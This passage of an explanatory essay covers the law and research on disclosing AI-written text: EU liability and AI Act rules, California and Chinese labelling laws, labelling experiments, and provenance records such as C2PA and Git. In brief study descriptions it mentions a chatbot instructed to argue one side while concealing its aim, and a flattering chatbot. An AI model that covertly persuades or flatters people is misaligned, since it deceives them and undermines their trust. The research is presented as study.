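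English courts can also issue a Norwich Pharmacal order, named after a 1974 case, which requires someone mixed up in wrongdoing, even innocently, to identify the wrongdoer. A court could in principle order a news outlet to name the company behind a defamatory summary on its site. The claimant would still need some reason to think that another company was involved. Even then, proving that the software failed may be difficult, as the sub-postmasters found when courts presumed that the Post Office's Horizon software worked.

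The European Union has gone furthest in easing the burden of proof. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Article 9 requires a defendant to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not disclose the required evidence, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective. A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. These rules would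 help a patient who suspected that the clinic's AI had doubled her dose but could not explain how.

Article 9 would not help her find the provider, because it applies only to a defendant, so she must already have sued the right company. Under the directive's rule for unknown manufacturers, a distributor can become liable if it fails to name its supplier within a month of a request. But a clinic that uses a drafting tool to write letters is not distributing the tool to its patients, so the rule probably would not apply to the clinic.

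The directive may not cover wrong information. In a 2021 case under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the error was in its advice. The provider of a drafting tool could argue that a wrong dose is also bad information. The patient could answer that the software itself malfunctioned. That seems the stronger argument, but no court has yet tested it under the new directive.

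Many victims of hidden AI would have no claim under the directive, because it compensates individuals only for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property or personal data. A publisher could not claim for lost sales, nor an individual for a damaged reputation.

The European Commission had proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have gone further by letting courts order disclosure about a high-risk AI system before a lawsuit began, including from the organisation using it. The patient could then have asked the clinic for evidence without first suing the provider, if she suspected the tool and it counted as high-risk. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025.

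## Do labels help?

A label on the clinic's reply would have given the patient a reason to ask about the company behind the drafting tool. Labels might also change whether readers believe a text, how much they trust its sender, whom they blame for its mistakes, how carefully they check it, and whether writers admit to using AI. The evidence is better on belief and trust than on blame and checking. It suggests that a bare notice that AI was involved has little effect on people's opinions, often lowers their trust in the sender somewhat, and does not help them tell true claims from false ones.

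### Belief and persuasion

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) asked 1,601 Americans to read a message in favour of one of four little-debated policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but some participants read that the author was an expert AI model, others read that it was a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label.

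On average, the messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made a difference of only 0.11 points compared with no label, and the confidence interval of roughly −1.7 to 2.0 makes a large effect unlikely. Participants noticed the label, since 94.6% of those who saw it believed it. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it.

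This is a useful test for hidden AI because the label gave many people new information. Among participants who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. But the label described the AI as an expert, which may have reassured people who would have distrusted a plainer notice.

In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults, drawn at random from postal addresses, an article about universal basic income on a page that looked like BBC News. For half of the participants, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated the report. They rated the article 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale than the other half did and were slightly less interested in the policy, but they supported it just as much.

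Perceived accuracy fell less among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. Wang and colleagues' figures imply a fall of about 0.08 points for them and 0.24 for everyone else. When the survey took place in mid-2024, about half of the people asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, so the effect may have shrunk since then.

Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi had already found a similar effect with headlines in 2024. People considered headlines labelled as AI-generated less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true and written by a human. *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, 2026) reports that this happened because readers assumed AI had written the headlines with no human oversight. A newspaper that used such a label when AI had only shortened a reporter's headline could lose credibility,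 because readers would assume AI had done much more.

A label may even make false claims more believable. The Debrief reported on an experiment with more than 400 participants, published in the *Journal of Science Communication*, in which an AI label made false posts about science more credible and accurate ones less so. This is only one fairly small experiment, however, and Altay and Gilardi found that labels lowered belief in both true and false headlines.

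In July 2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) tested whether labels change how much a chatbot persuades people. Each of 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for one side. The chatbot shifted their views by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. A third group saw the label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its aim. Their views shifted by only 6.3 points.

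The plain label gave participants little new information, because at least 98% of them in every group knew they were talking to an AI. Almost 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that their results don't show whether labels help in social media feeds, where people may not know who or what produced a post. The larger effect of revealing the instructions may still be relevant there. The equivalent for a rewritten headline might be a notice that software had shortened the original to attract more readers.

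### The implied truth effect

A label on one item can change what people believe about unlabeled items. In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that fact-checkers' warnings on some false headlines could make people more likely to believe false headlines without a warning, which they called the implied truth effect. Readers who see warnings on some stories may assume that the unmarked ones have passed a fact-check.

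Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, looked for the same effect with AI labels. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and asked whether the events had really happened. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images were labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". On a scale from 0 to 1, either label lowered belief in the labelled image by about 0.09. Seeing labels on some images raised belief in the unlabelled ones by 0.019.

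That increase is harmful only if it extends to unlabelled AI images, since greater trust in real photographs is welcome. Pawelczyk and colleagues found a rise of 0.024 for real photographs and a smaller, non-significant rise of 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, but they had too few participants to be sure that the two rises differ. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which covers two experiments with 11,044 people in total, also reports that labelling only some AI content made the rest seem more authentic.

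These figures can be used to estimate what share of AI images must be labelled for labelling to do more good than harm. If a label lowers belief in an AI image by 0.091 and the lack of one raises belief by 0.019, average belief in AI images falls only when more than about 17% of them are labelled. With the 0.011 figure for unlabelled AI images, the threshold is about 11%. Both estimates assume that the increase stays the same when labels are rare, which may be wrong, because someone who sees one label a month probably infers very little from an image without one.

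Newspapers seem to be well below either threshold. At the rates Russell and colleagues found, about 90 of every 1,000 American newspaper articles would contain AI text, and about three of those would be labelled. Of the 997 unlabelled articles, 87 (8.7%) would contain AI text, so a missing label would be almost no evidence of human authorship. If newspapers labelled 90% of their AI text, only nine of 919 unlabelled articles would contain any, and a missing label would be informative.

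### Do readers check more carefully?

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways people might use labels. Labels might remind people to consider whether each post is true, labelled or not, or might make them examine only the labelled posts. People might also treat a label as a sign that a claim is false and a missing label as a sign that it is true.

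The researchers asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge news posts with images. AI-generated and other images each appeared with both true and false claims. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on all the AI images, and a third saw labels with some mistakes.

The results fit the last explanation best. Participants rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But the groups that saw labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. False claims with human-made images are common, because it is easy to attach a real photograph of one flood to a false story about another.

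Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They scored 0.41 on a measure where zero means guessing, compared with 0.47 for people who saw no labels, a difference that was only just significant. Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured judgments but not whether anybody looked up a claim. Still, one would expect better judgments if labels had made people think harder about the claims.

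The participants liked the labels anyway, and about three quarters wanted them on real social media. But they did not fully trust the labels. In the group where every AI image had a label, 67% said they had noticed AI images without one.

More specific labels change what people think of an AI but may not change what they do. Ibrahim and colleagues gave 2,610 people a flattering chatbot with no label, a basic AI notice, or one of two warnings about its flattery. The basic notice had no detectable effect on how they saw the chatbot. The warnings made it seem less objective but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. With AI-generated images on social media, *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) reports that people found more detailed labels clearer and more trustworthy, and engaged with the posts just as much. That is good news for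 platforms worried about losing users, but people who find a label clear may still not check the content.

Readers who see the notice "AI may make mistakes" still don't know where to look for them. Suppose the nurse has 20 seconds to read a 150-word reply. With that notice at the top, he would have to suspect every word. If the software highlighted "10 mg" and displayed the prescription for 5 mg beside it, he could find the error quickly. Similarly, Google could print the publisher's headline under the AI-written one. The original should be visible without a click, since the people in Pew's study hardly ever opened the links in AI summaries.

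Labels on particular words have limits too. They work best when AI has changed only a few words of a human text, because in a fully generated summary every word would need highlighting. They also can't mark an omission, such as the missing explanation in the search answer about twins. If the nurse gets used to highlights, he may stop reading the words between them, which would be an implied truth effect within a single document. These are predictions from related findings, and an experiment with planted errors could test them.

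### What a label does to the sender

People often judge a sender's character from a personal message. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies, with 399 participants in total, on how an AI label affects that judgment. Participants imagined organising a neighbourhood event with a friend called John, who then sent them a message. Some saw a note saying that parts of the message "were written with the help of AI".

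The first study, with 119 people, measured how much the message revealed about John. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to write it. The researchers divided the warm rating by the sum of the two. Ratings of 8 and 2, for example, give 0.8, which makes the message good evidence of warmth. A score of 0.5 means it is no evidence either way. Without the label, an apology averaged 0.75 and a message blaming the participant averaged 0.39. Both averaged 0.50 with the label.

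In the second study, 280 people rated John's warmth on a seven-point scale after one of four kinds of message.

| John's message | Warmth without label | Warmth with label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The AI label made John seem clearly less warm when he expressed thanks or apologised, but not when he bragged or blamed the participant. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that AI labels make a message weaker evidence of the sender's character, whether the message is kind or unkind. They suggest this could explain why the Allo users in Hohenstein and Jung's experiment were lenient towards a difficult partner.

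The evidence that a label affects warmth is much stronger for kind messages. The small increases in warmth for brags and blame were not significant, and neither was the change for the blaming message in the first study. The results show that a label does not make an unkind sender seem colder, but they don't establish that it makes him seem warmer. The label also lowered ratings of John's competence, from 4.70 to 4.09 on average across all four messages. When participants explained why he had used AI, they mostly thought he had needed help finding the right words, and few attributed it to bad character.

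In Sahebi and colleagues' experiment, 547 people read a work email or a social media post in which someone called JT argued for remote work. They then learned that JT had written it alone, that JT had used AI to help refine it, or that AI had written all of it. On a seven-point scale, they rated JT's trustworthiness at 5.59, 4.80 and 4.15 respectively for the social media post, and at 5.53, 5.38 and 4.11 for the work email.

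AI assistance lowered trust in JT somewhat on social media, but made no significant difference in a work email. People seem to accept a colleague polishing an email with AI, but not handing over the whole task. Participants rated disclosure as important, at 5.40 out of 7, and on average did not expect it to make them think worse of a text. The researchers call wanting disclosure but penalising it the "disclosure paradox".

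The experiment probably overstates how much trust a writer loses by disclosing AI help. Its comparison group read a statement that JT had used no AI, whereas a writer who hides AI use usually says nothing about it. That statement may itself have raised the group's trust.

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann compared people who disclosed AI use with people who did not in the 13 experiments of *The transparency dilemma* (2025). The experiments involved professors, analysts, supervisors and investment funds, among others. Those who disclosed were consistently trusted less, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Softer wording, such as a note that AI had only proofread the text, did not prevent the loss of trust, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. This is hard to reconcile with the result for JT's work email, though the two teams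 may have used different tasks or comparisons.

Schilke and Reimann (2026), in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust*, attribute the loss of trust to three impressions: that the person is departing from normal practice, is less committed to the work, and is less genuine. An experiment with very short stories, reported in *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), fits the idea about commitment. Labels had no reliable effect on how much 254 readers enjoyed a story or how creative they thought it was, but readers guessed that a story with a human label had taken about two and a half hours to write, far longer than the same story with an AI label. People can therefore like a text just as much and still give its author less credit.

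News outlets can lose trust when readers wrongly believe they used AI. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a similar AI-generated image. Many participants thought the real photograph was AI-generated. Among them, the outlet's perceived quality and demand for its newsletter were about 10 percentage points lower. Labels reduced these penalties modestly but did little to correct the mistaken beliefs. The researchers assigned the images at random but not the beliefs, so some of these participants may have suspected AI because they already thought poorly of the article.

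### Labels and blame

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the plain AI label did not make participants judge the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly. Participants who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. This suggests that people blame an organisation more when they learn what it told the AI to do. But participants were judging deliberate manipulation, which is very different from an accidental error in a summary.

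Sahebi and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people held a writer less responsible for a text the more an AI tool or another person had helped with it. If a label similarly reduces the blame on the named source, how much of that blame shifts to the AI provider probably depends on whether the label names the provider. Readers who see "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" know which company to complain to, unlike readers who see only "AI-generated."

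A label can also shift responsibility to the reader, as OpenAI's warnings did in the Walters case. A company could therefore benefit from a warning even if nobody checks more carefully because of it.

### Why people keep quiet

People will tend to hide their AI use if disclosing it makes others trust them less and hiding it has no consequences. Many workers face this choice, since about half of the respondents to a global survey of 13,000 people had used AI at work, according to an article on the University of Arizona's website. Some of the Chinese journalists in Ye's example didn't disclose their AI use because they feared seeming lazy. Schilke and Reimann warn that the loss of trust can lead people to hide their AI use, and that people who follow disclosure rules can be worse off even when their work is just as good.

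Even if readers became suspicious of unlabelled text, that might not solve this problem. Readers gave JT's social media post 5.59 for trust if JT had written it alone and 4.80 if AI had helped. If they came to believe that half of all unlabelled posts involved AI, they might give each one the average of the two ratings, about 5.2. Someone who used AI would then still gain 0.4 points by leaving off the label, while someone who wrote alone would lose 0.4 points because other people hid their use of AI.

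Each user who stops disclosing AI use makes unlabelled posts a little more suspect, but users still do better by not disclosing. That advantage disappears only when readers assume that every unlabelled post involves AI, and by then labels would add no information. Voluntary labelling is therefore likely to break down where disclosure greatly reduces trust, as on social media. It has a better chance with work emails, where AI assistance did JT little harm.

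The main argument for disclosing anyway is that getting caught damages trust more. In Schilke and Reimann's later experiments, people who used AI lost more of others' trust when a third party exposed them than when they disclosed it themselves. Schilke called exposure "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned".

Whether a writer keeps more trust by disclosing AI use depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose disclosure reduces trust by one unit and exposure reduces it by two. Hiding the AI then loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above 50%. If exposure reduces trust by four units, the threshold falls to 25%. Most readers can't recognise AI text, so for a single email the chance is probably far below either figure. It is higher for someone who publishes a lot, because one discovery can lead people to search the rest of their work.

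These incentives apply only to people who know about the AI. The BBC could not have labelled Apple's summaries, and the nurse could not have labelled a draft that he thought a colleague had written. In such cases only the provider or deployer can add the label, and it has less to lose by leaving it off, since readers who don't know about the AI will probably blame the named source. A reliable record of which system wrote the text would make these companies more likely to be found out and give them a stronger reason to disclose.

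## What do disclosure rules and provenance records change?

The European Union, California and China require some notices about AI that companies have little reason to give voluntarily. But the EU and California waive the visible notice for certain texts once a person has reviewed them, and the EU's rule on labelling text does not cover private messages. A stored record can show whether the software or the sender introduced a mistake, which a notice can't. Somebody has to keep that record, though, and text is easily separated from it.

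### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and Article 50 contains its transparency duties.

| Clause | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider | Design AI that interacts directly with people so that they know it is AI, unless this is obvious |
| 50(2) | Provider | Mark AI-generated or AI-altered text, images, audio and video in a form software can read, and make the marks detectable |
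| 50(3) | Deployer | Tell people when a system infers their emotions or sorts them into categories from biometric data |
| 50(4) | Deployer | Visibly label deepfakes, and AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest |
| 50(5) | Both | Give this information clearly, at the latest when a person first meets the system or its output |

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty in Article 50(2). The extension came from an amending regulation that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 and that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Lawmakers shortened the grace period from the six months first proposed, SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reported. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up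 to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, gives companies a standard way to comply with the marking and labelling duties. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) summarises its commitments. The Commission has assessed the code as adequate, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (European Commission, 2026). Several Lithuanian and Greek news sites signed the part on labelling. Apple, whose software wrote the Mangione alert, is not on the published list. Companies that don't sign must still obey Article 50 and show in some other way that they do.

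### How far the clauses reach

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the most detailed account of what Article 50 covers. They do not bind the courts, but regulators will probably follow them.

Disclosure rules place the greatest burden on AI agents or their hosts. An agent that emails a dentist to move an appointment must disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. If the provider can't predict whether an agent will deal with people, the provider must design it to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person.

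The disclosure duty in Article 50(1) does not apply when the AI's output reaches the recipient through a person. The European Commission gives the example of customer service staff who use AI tools to help them communicate. It adds that companies must not use the mere possibility of human review to avoid disclosure, so a person must have properly reviewed and sent the text. The clause also does not cover autocomplete, spam filters or translation tools.

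The marking duty in Article 50(2) is broader and covers summaries and substantial rewriting. But these marks are for software to read, and they help only a person who already wants to know where a text came from. The guidelines interpret "first exposure" to a mark as the moment when somebody decides to check, and a patient who believes a nurse wrote her letter has no reason to check.

She might not be able to check anyway. According to the law firm PLMJ, companies under the final code will let only specialists use less reliable methods, such as detecting watermarks in free-form text. A text watermark is usually a statistical pattern in word choice. It is hard to detect in a short message, and editing can destroy it.

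These rules would probably not have required a visible label on the Mangione alert. The labelling duty in Article 50(4) applies only to published text. The European Commission excludes a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it, and Apple could argue the same for a summary on one person's phone. The italics that Apple later added may therefore be more than Article 50 requires. It is unclear whether the alert would have needed a mark. Summaries normally do, but the guidelines exempt very short outputs, such as single words and image captions, and a four-word claim may be short enough to qualify.

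Google's replacement headlines fit Article 50(4) better, because many people could see the same one. "US reverses foreign drone ban" concerns a matter of public interest, though "Steam Machine price revealed" arguably doesn't. Google could not rely on the publisher's review of the article, because the guidelines treat any substantive AI change after editorial sign-off as unreviewed. On this reading, Google would have to label the drone headline in the EU unless its own staff had reviewed it and Google accepted editorial responsibility.

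### Edits that count as minor

Article 50(2) does not apply when an AI system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the user's input. The guidelines' examples of minor changes include grammar correction, light polishing, image sharpening and translation. The draft guidelines had treated translation as a substantive change that needed a mark, according to the law firm Covington.

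There is a good case for this exception. If every spellchecked email carried an AI mark, readers would learn almost nothing from it, and it would appear more often on emails from people writing in a second language. Many readers also request translations themselves, so they know that software produced them.

The exception depends on the meaning staying the same, but the provider cannot know in advance when it will change. Meta's translation of a condolence message from Karnataka's chief minister said that the chief minister himself had died, and Meta's system could not distinguish this error from its ordinary translations. An exception for translation in general therefore covers harmful errors along with harmless output. YouTube might similarly defend its unannounced processing of creators' videos as sharpening.

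Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act covers content that AI generates or alters, so it does not cover filtering, where a system only selects or ranks existing posts. It would not have required Facebook to tell the users in the study by Eslami and colleagues that an algorithm was hiding their friends' posts.

### Text that a human has reviewed

Article 50(4) does not require a label on published text if a human has reviewed it or an editor has controlled it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. Under the European Commission's standard, the reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, including the facts. Correcting the grammar, approving the text at a glance or having another AI review it is not enough. The name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility should also be easy to find.

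A publisher that meets this standard arguably gives readers more than a label would, because it checks the article and tells them where to complain. It also avoids the loss of trust that AI labels cause even when an article is accurate, so the exception gives publishers a reason to pay someone to check.

The EU disclosure rule rewards publishers equally for checking AI text and for claiming to have checked it. Readers who see an unlabelled article can't tell whether a person wrote it, an editor carefully reviewed an AI draft, or the publisher broke the law. Russell and colleagues found hallucinated claims in newspaper articles, some of which had presumably passed an editor, though that editor's review may not have met the EU standard.

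This exception is irrelevant to most workplace text, because the guidelines exclude private correspondence and an organisation's internal documents from "published" text. Article 50(4) would therefore not apply to a reference for a job applicant, the minutes of a meeting or a clinic's letter.

### Messages to patients in California

Under the California law *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must begin each letter or email with a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message.

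In one earlier version of the bill, a message that a clinician had reviewed still needed a disclaimer, which could mention the review, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) of a later version lists the exemption as a recent amendment, but still describes a notice stating that AI generated the message and a human reviewed it. That notice would have been accurate and would have reassured most patients. The California Hospital Association and California Medical Association took a neutral position on the amended bill. In *AB 3030 (Calderon)*, a letter to a Senate committee, they accepted that patients want to know whether messages "really came from those providers".

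The law does not define "read and reviewed", and it does not require the reviewer to know that AI wrote the message. The nurse in the invented clinic case read the reply but thought a colleague had written it. If that counts as a review, the clinic owed the patient no notice, and hiding the tool from its own staff would not have broken this law.

### Can review replace a notice?

The invented example of 1,000 AI-written messages is a rough test of the idea. If the recipients knew about the AI but nobody checked the messages before sending, 44 of the 50 errors would get through. About 25 would get through if only the senders knew and they checked the messages, and 23 if the senders checked and the recipients were also told. At these made-up rates, a real review prevents far more errors than a notice, and adding the notice prevents only about two more, so lawmakers who had to choose one would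 be right to choose review.

At the rates used earlier for noticing and reporting errors, however, the provider would receive about 1.4 reports if recipients knew about the AI and 0.4 if they didn't. Having the sender review a message doesn't inform the patient that there is any software to report or help her decide whom to blame.

The comparison also assumes that the reviewers know about the AI and look for its mistakes. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, the physicians who missed planted errors could all truthfully have said that they had read the drafts. A clinic can also both review a draft and tell the patient about the AI, which takes one extra sentence and might lose some of the patient's trust.

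### China's labels and logs

China relies less on human review. The central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, require online services to put a visible label on AI content that might confuse the public and a hidden label in the metadata of every AI-generated file. The hidden label must include the provider's name or code and a reference number. Platforms have to check for it and add a visible notice when they find it. People who post AI content must declare it.

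The measures contain no exemption for text that a human has reviewed. A user can ask a provider for output without the visible label, but the provider must first explain the user's duty to label it and must keep logs for at least six months. The hidden label stays in the file, so an investigator can check it and the logs even if readers see no label.

Ten months of enforcement have shown that China's scheme for labelling AI-generated content breaks down easily. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) reports that a screenshot, a change of format or an upload to another platform can remove the hidden label. One ByteDance service gives paying customers output without visible watermarks. When the metadata is missing, platforms rely on detectors. Commercial detectors recognised 91% of fully AI-made images but only 55% of real images that AI had partly altered. Platforms have also wrongly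 flagged human work, and some artists now stream themselves drawing to prove that they made it.

Even an intact label does not give the content's full history. According to Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, a Chinese official explained that the hidden label keeps details of only the most recent platform in order to limit costs.

### The missing first draft

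A dispute over American police reports shows what happens when nobody keeps a record of how a document was written. In 2024 Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, launched Draft One. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft report. The officer fills in the gaps, edits the text and signs it.

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported that Draft One, Axon's AI tool for writing police reports, did not save its first drafts. If a report contained a false statement, nobody could later tell whether the AI had written it or the officer had added it. The EFF warned that an officer whose testimony contradicted the report could blame the AI. It quoted an Axon product manager who said the company discarded the drafts by design, to spare police and prosecutors "disclosure headaches".

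Axon replied that Draft One followed existing practice, in which police keep only the final report. It also pointed out that the system logs its use and that the camera recording is kept. These points are reasonable, and the recording is better evidence of what happened than any draft, but it can't show whether the officer or the software introduced a mistake. When an officer writes alone, every version is the officer's own account, but with Draft One, software generates the first version, which isn't a firsthand account.

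California sided with the EFF in SB 524, which has been in force since January 2026. Police who write a report partly or wholly with AI must disclose this in the report and name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The police must keep the first draft for as long as they keep the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which recordings it drew on.

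| Rule | Does human review remove the visible notice? | What record must someone keep? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, published text | Yes, if someone holds editorial responsibility | A machine-readable mark, but no full history |
| California, patient messages | Yes, if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message | None specified |
| China, online AI content | No, but users can request output without a visible label | A hidden label, and logs for six months if the visible label is absent |
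| California, police reports | No, the law requires both | The first draft, the user's identity and the recordings used |

California thus lets a signature replace the notice in a clinic but requires both in a police station. This may be because defence lawyers will test a police report in court and need to know how it was produced. Although she had no lawyer at the time, a patient given the wrong dose needs the same kind of information.

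### How a signed record works

The best-known standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. Software that follows the standard records statements about a file, for example that an AI generated it or that someone cropped it. It then computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the statements and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. A later editor's software can add a new signed record that refers to the old one.

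The signature shows who made the statements but not whether they are true. If a clinic falsely stated that a nurse wrote a letter, the signature would preserve that false statement.

The EU code calls for providers to add signed metadata and an invisible watermark. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, notes that the code doesn't specify a metadata technology, but that only C2PA fits its description. IPTC also notes that no existing method meets all four of the AI Act's requirements for marks: effectiveness, reliability, robustness and interoperability. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detection systems work together.

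Provenance is hardest to preserve for text. A photograph's metadata is stored in its file, but someone who copies a paragraph from a document into an email usually copies only the words. The code forbids signatories to strip metadata deliberately, but this doesn't prevent its loss through ordinary copying and pasting. A provider could keep a log of its outputs and check a disputed text against it. An earlier draft of the code suggested this for text, according to Mondaq, but logging is optional in the final version. The European Commission also confirms that Article 50 does not require providers to keep a full history of who changed what.

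### Naming the AI in computer code

Programmers have an advantage here because their tools already record the history of their text. Most software projects use Git, a program that stores every change with its author, date and a short explanation. Its "blame" command shows who last changed each line.

Many projects now record the AI in this history, and some coding tools do so automatically by listing themselves as co-authors. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the Linux operating system, asks contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line that names the AI tool and its version. Only a human may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which contributors use to certify that they have the right to submit the code. That person must first review the AI's work and takes full responsibility for it.

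The rule combines disclosure with a named person who answers for the result, and it adds one line to each change. It also helps with reporting, because developers who find the same bug in several changes can check whether the same tool assisted with all of them. But the rule depends on honesty, because a contributor who omits the line may never be caught. The line also doesn't show which parts the AI wrote. The guidelines exempt source code from the marking duty, so lawmakers have left this field to programmers.

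### A record for one email

Email has no equivalent of Git, but an email program could store a similar record. Suppose Dana, who works for a letting agency, writes to a tenant: "The plumber can come on Tuesday, any time after two. If that's no good, ring me." She asks an AI assistant to make it more formal, glances at the result and sends it. The tenant takes an hour off work to be home at two, and the plumber arrives at half past four. The stored record might look like this.

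| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool | The assistant's name, version and provider |
| Instruction | "Make this more formal" |
| First change | "any time after two" became "at 2 p.m." |
| Second change | "If that's no good, ring me" became "Please call if this is inconvenient" |
| Reviewer | Dana, who approved the text at 10:42 |
| Report errors to | The agency's corrections mailbox, which forwards software faults to the provider |

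Without the record, the tenant would probably blame the plumber for being late. Dana, who remembers writing "any time after two", might think the tenant had misread her email. The record shows that the assistant introduced the error and that Dana approved it. It doesn't determine how much blame each deserves, because it can't show whether Dana had time to read the message properly.

Whether a record helps people check a message depends mostly on when they see it. The program would have helped Dana most by highlighting the two changes before she pressed "send". The tenant could check them too if the email showed the original wording, though many senders would not want that. A record that stays on the agency's server helps only after something has gone wrong.

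The record helps most with reporting errors, if the email tells the tenant about the AI and gives the corrections address. The provider then receives the original, the altered version and the instruction, which is enough to look for the same fault elsewhere. When an AI writes a message from scratch, there is no original to compare, so the record would have to include whatever the AI worked from, such as the prescription for 5 mg in the case of the clinic's reply.

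### What records cost

A few lines of text are easy to store but take time to review. If Dana sends 40 AI-edited emails a day and spends 15 seconds checking the changes in each, the checking takes 10 minutes a day, or about 37 hours over a 220-day working year. An agency that bought the assistant to save time may not allow her those hours. She would then approve the changes unread, and the record would still name her as the reviewer.

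Drafts also contain things that people decided not to send. If Dana had first written that the tenant was always complaining, the record would preserve the remark, and the tenant might obtain it in a lawsuit. A clinic's records would hold extra copies of patients' medical details. Under the EU guidelines, marks should show how content came about without processing information about its creator. A record that also names the reviewer would need its own justification under data protection law. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group, warned during the drafting of the EU code that what counts as personal data in signed metadata is "genuinely contested".

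Managers can also use the same record to monitor staff. They could see that Dana approved a message after four seconds, or rank employees by how much of their writing AI had changed. Ye warns that workers who expect to lose credit for using AI will avoid logged systems and use private tools instead. Dana might paste her email into a chatbot on her own phone and copy the answer back, and the agency's record would then wrongly show that she had written every word herself.

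An employer can reduce this risk by recording changes to the text but not keystrokes or working time, opening the records only when someone reports an error, and deleting them after a fixed period. The right period depends on how long errors take to be found. Six months would be ample for records of a plumber's visit, but the bug in Xerox's copiers went undiscovered for eight years.
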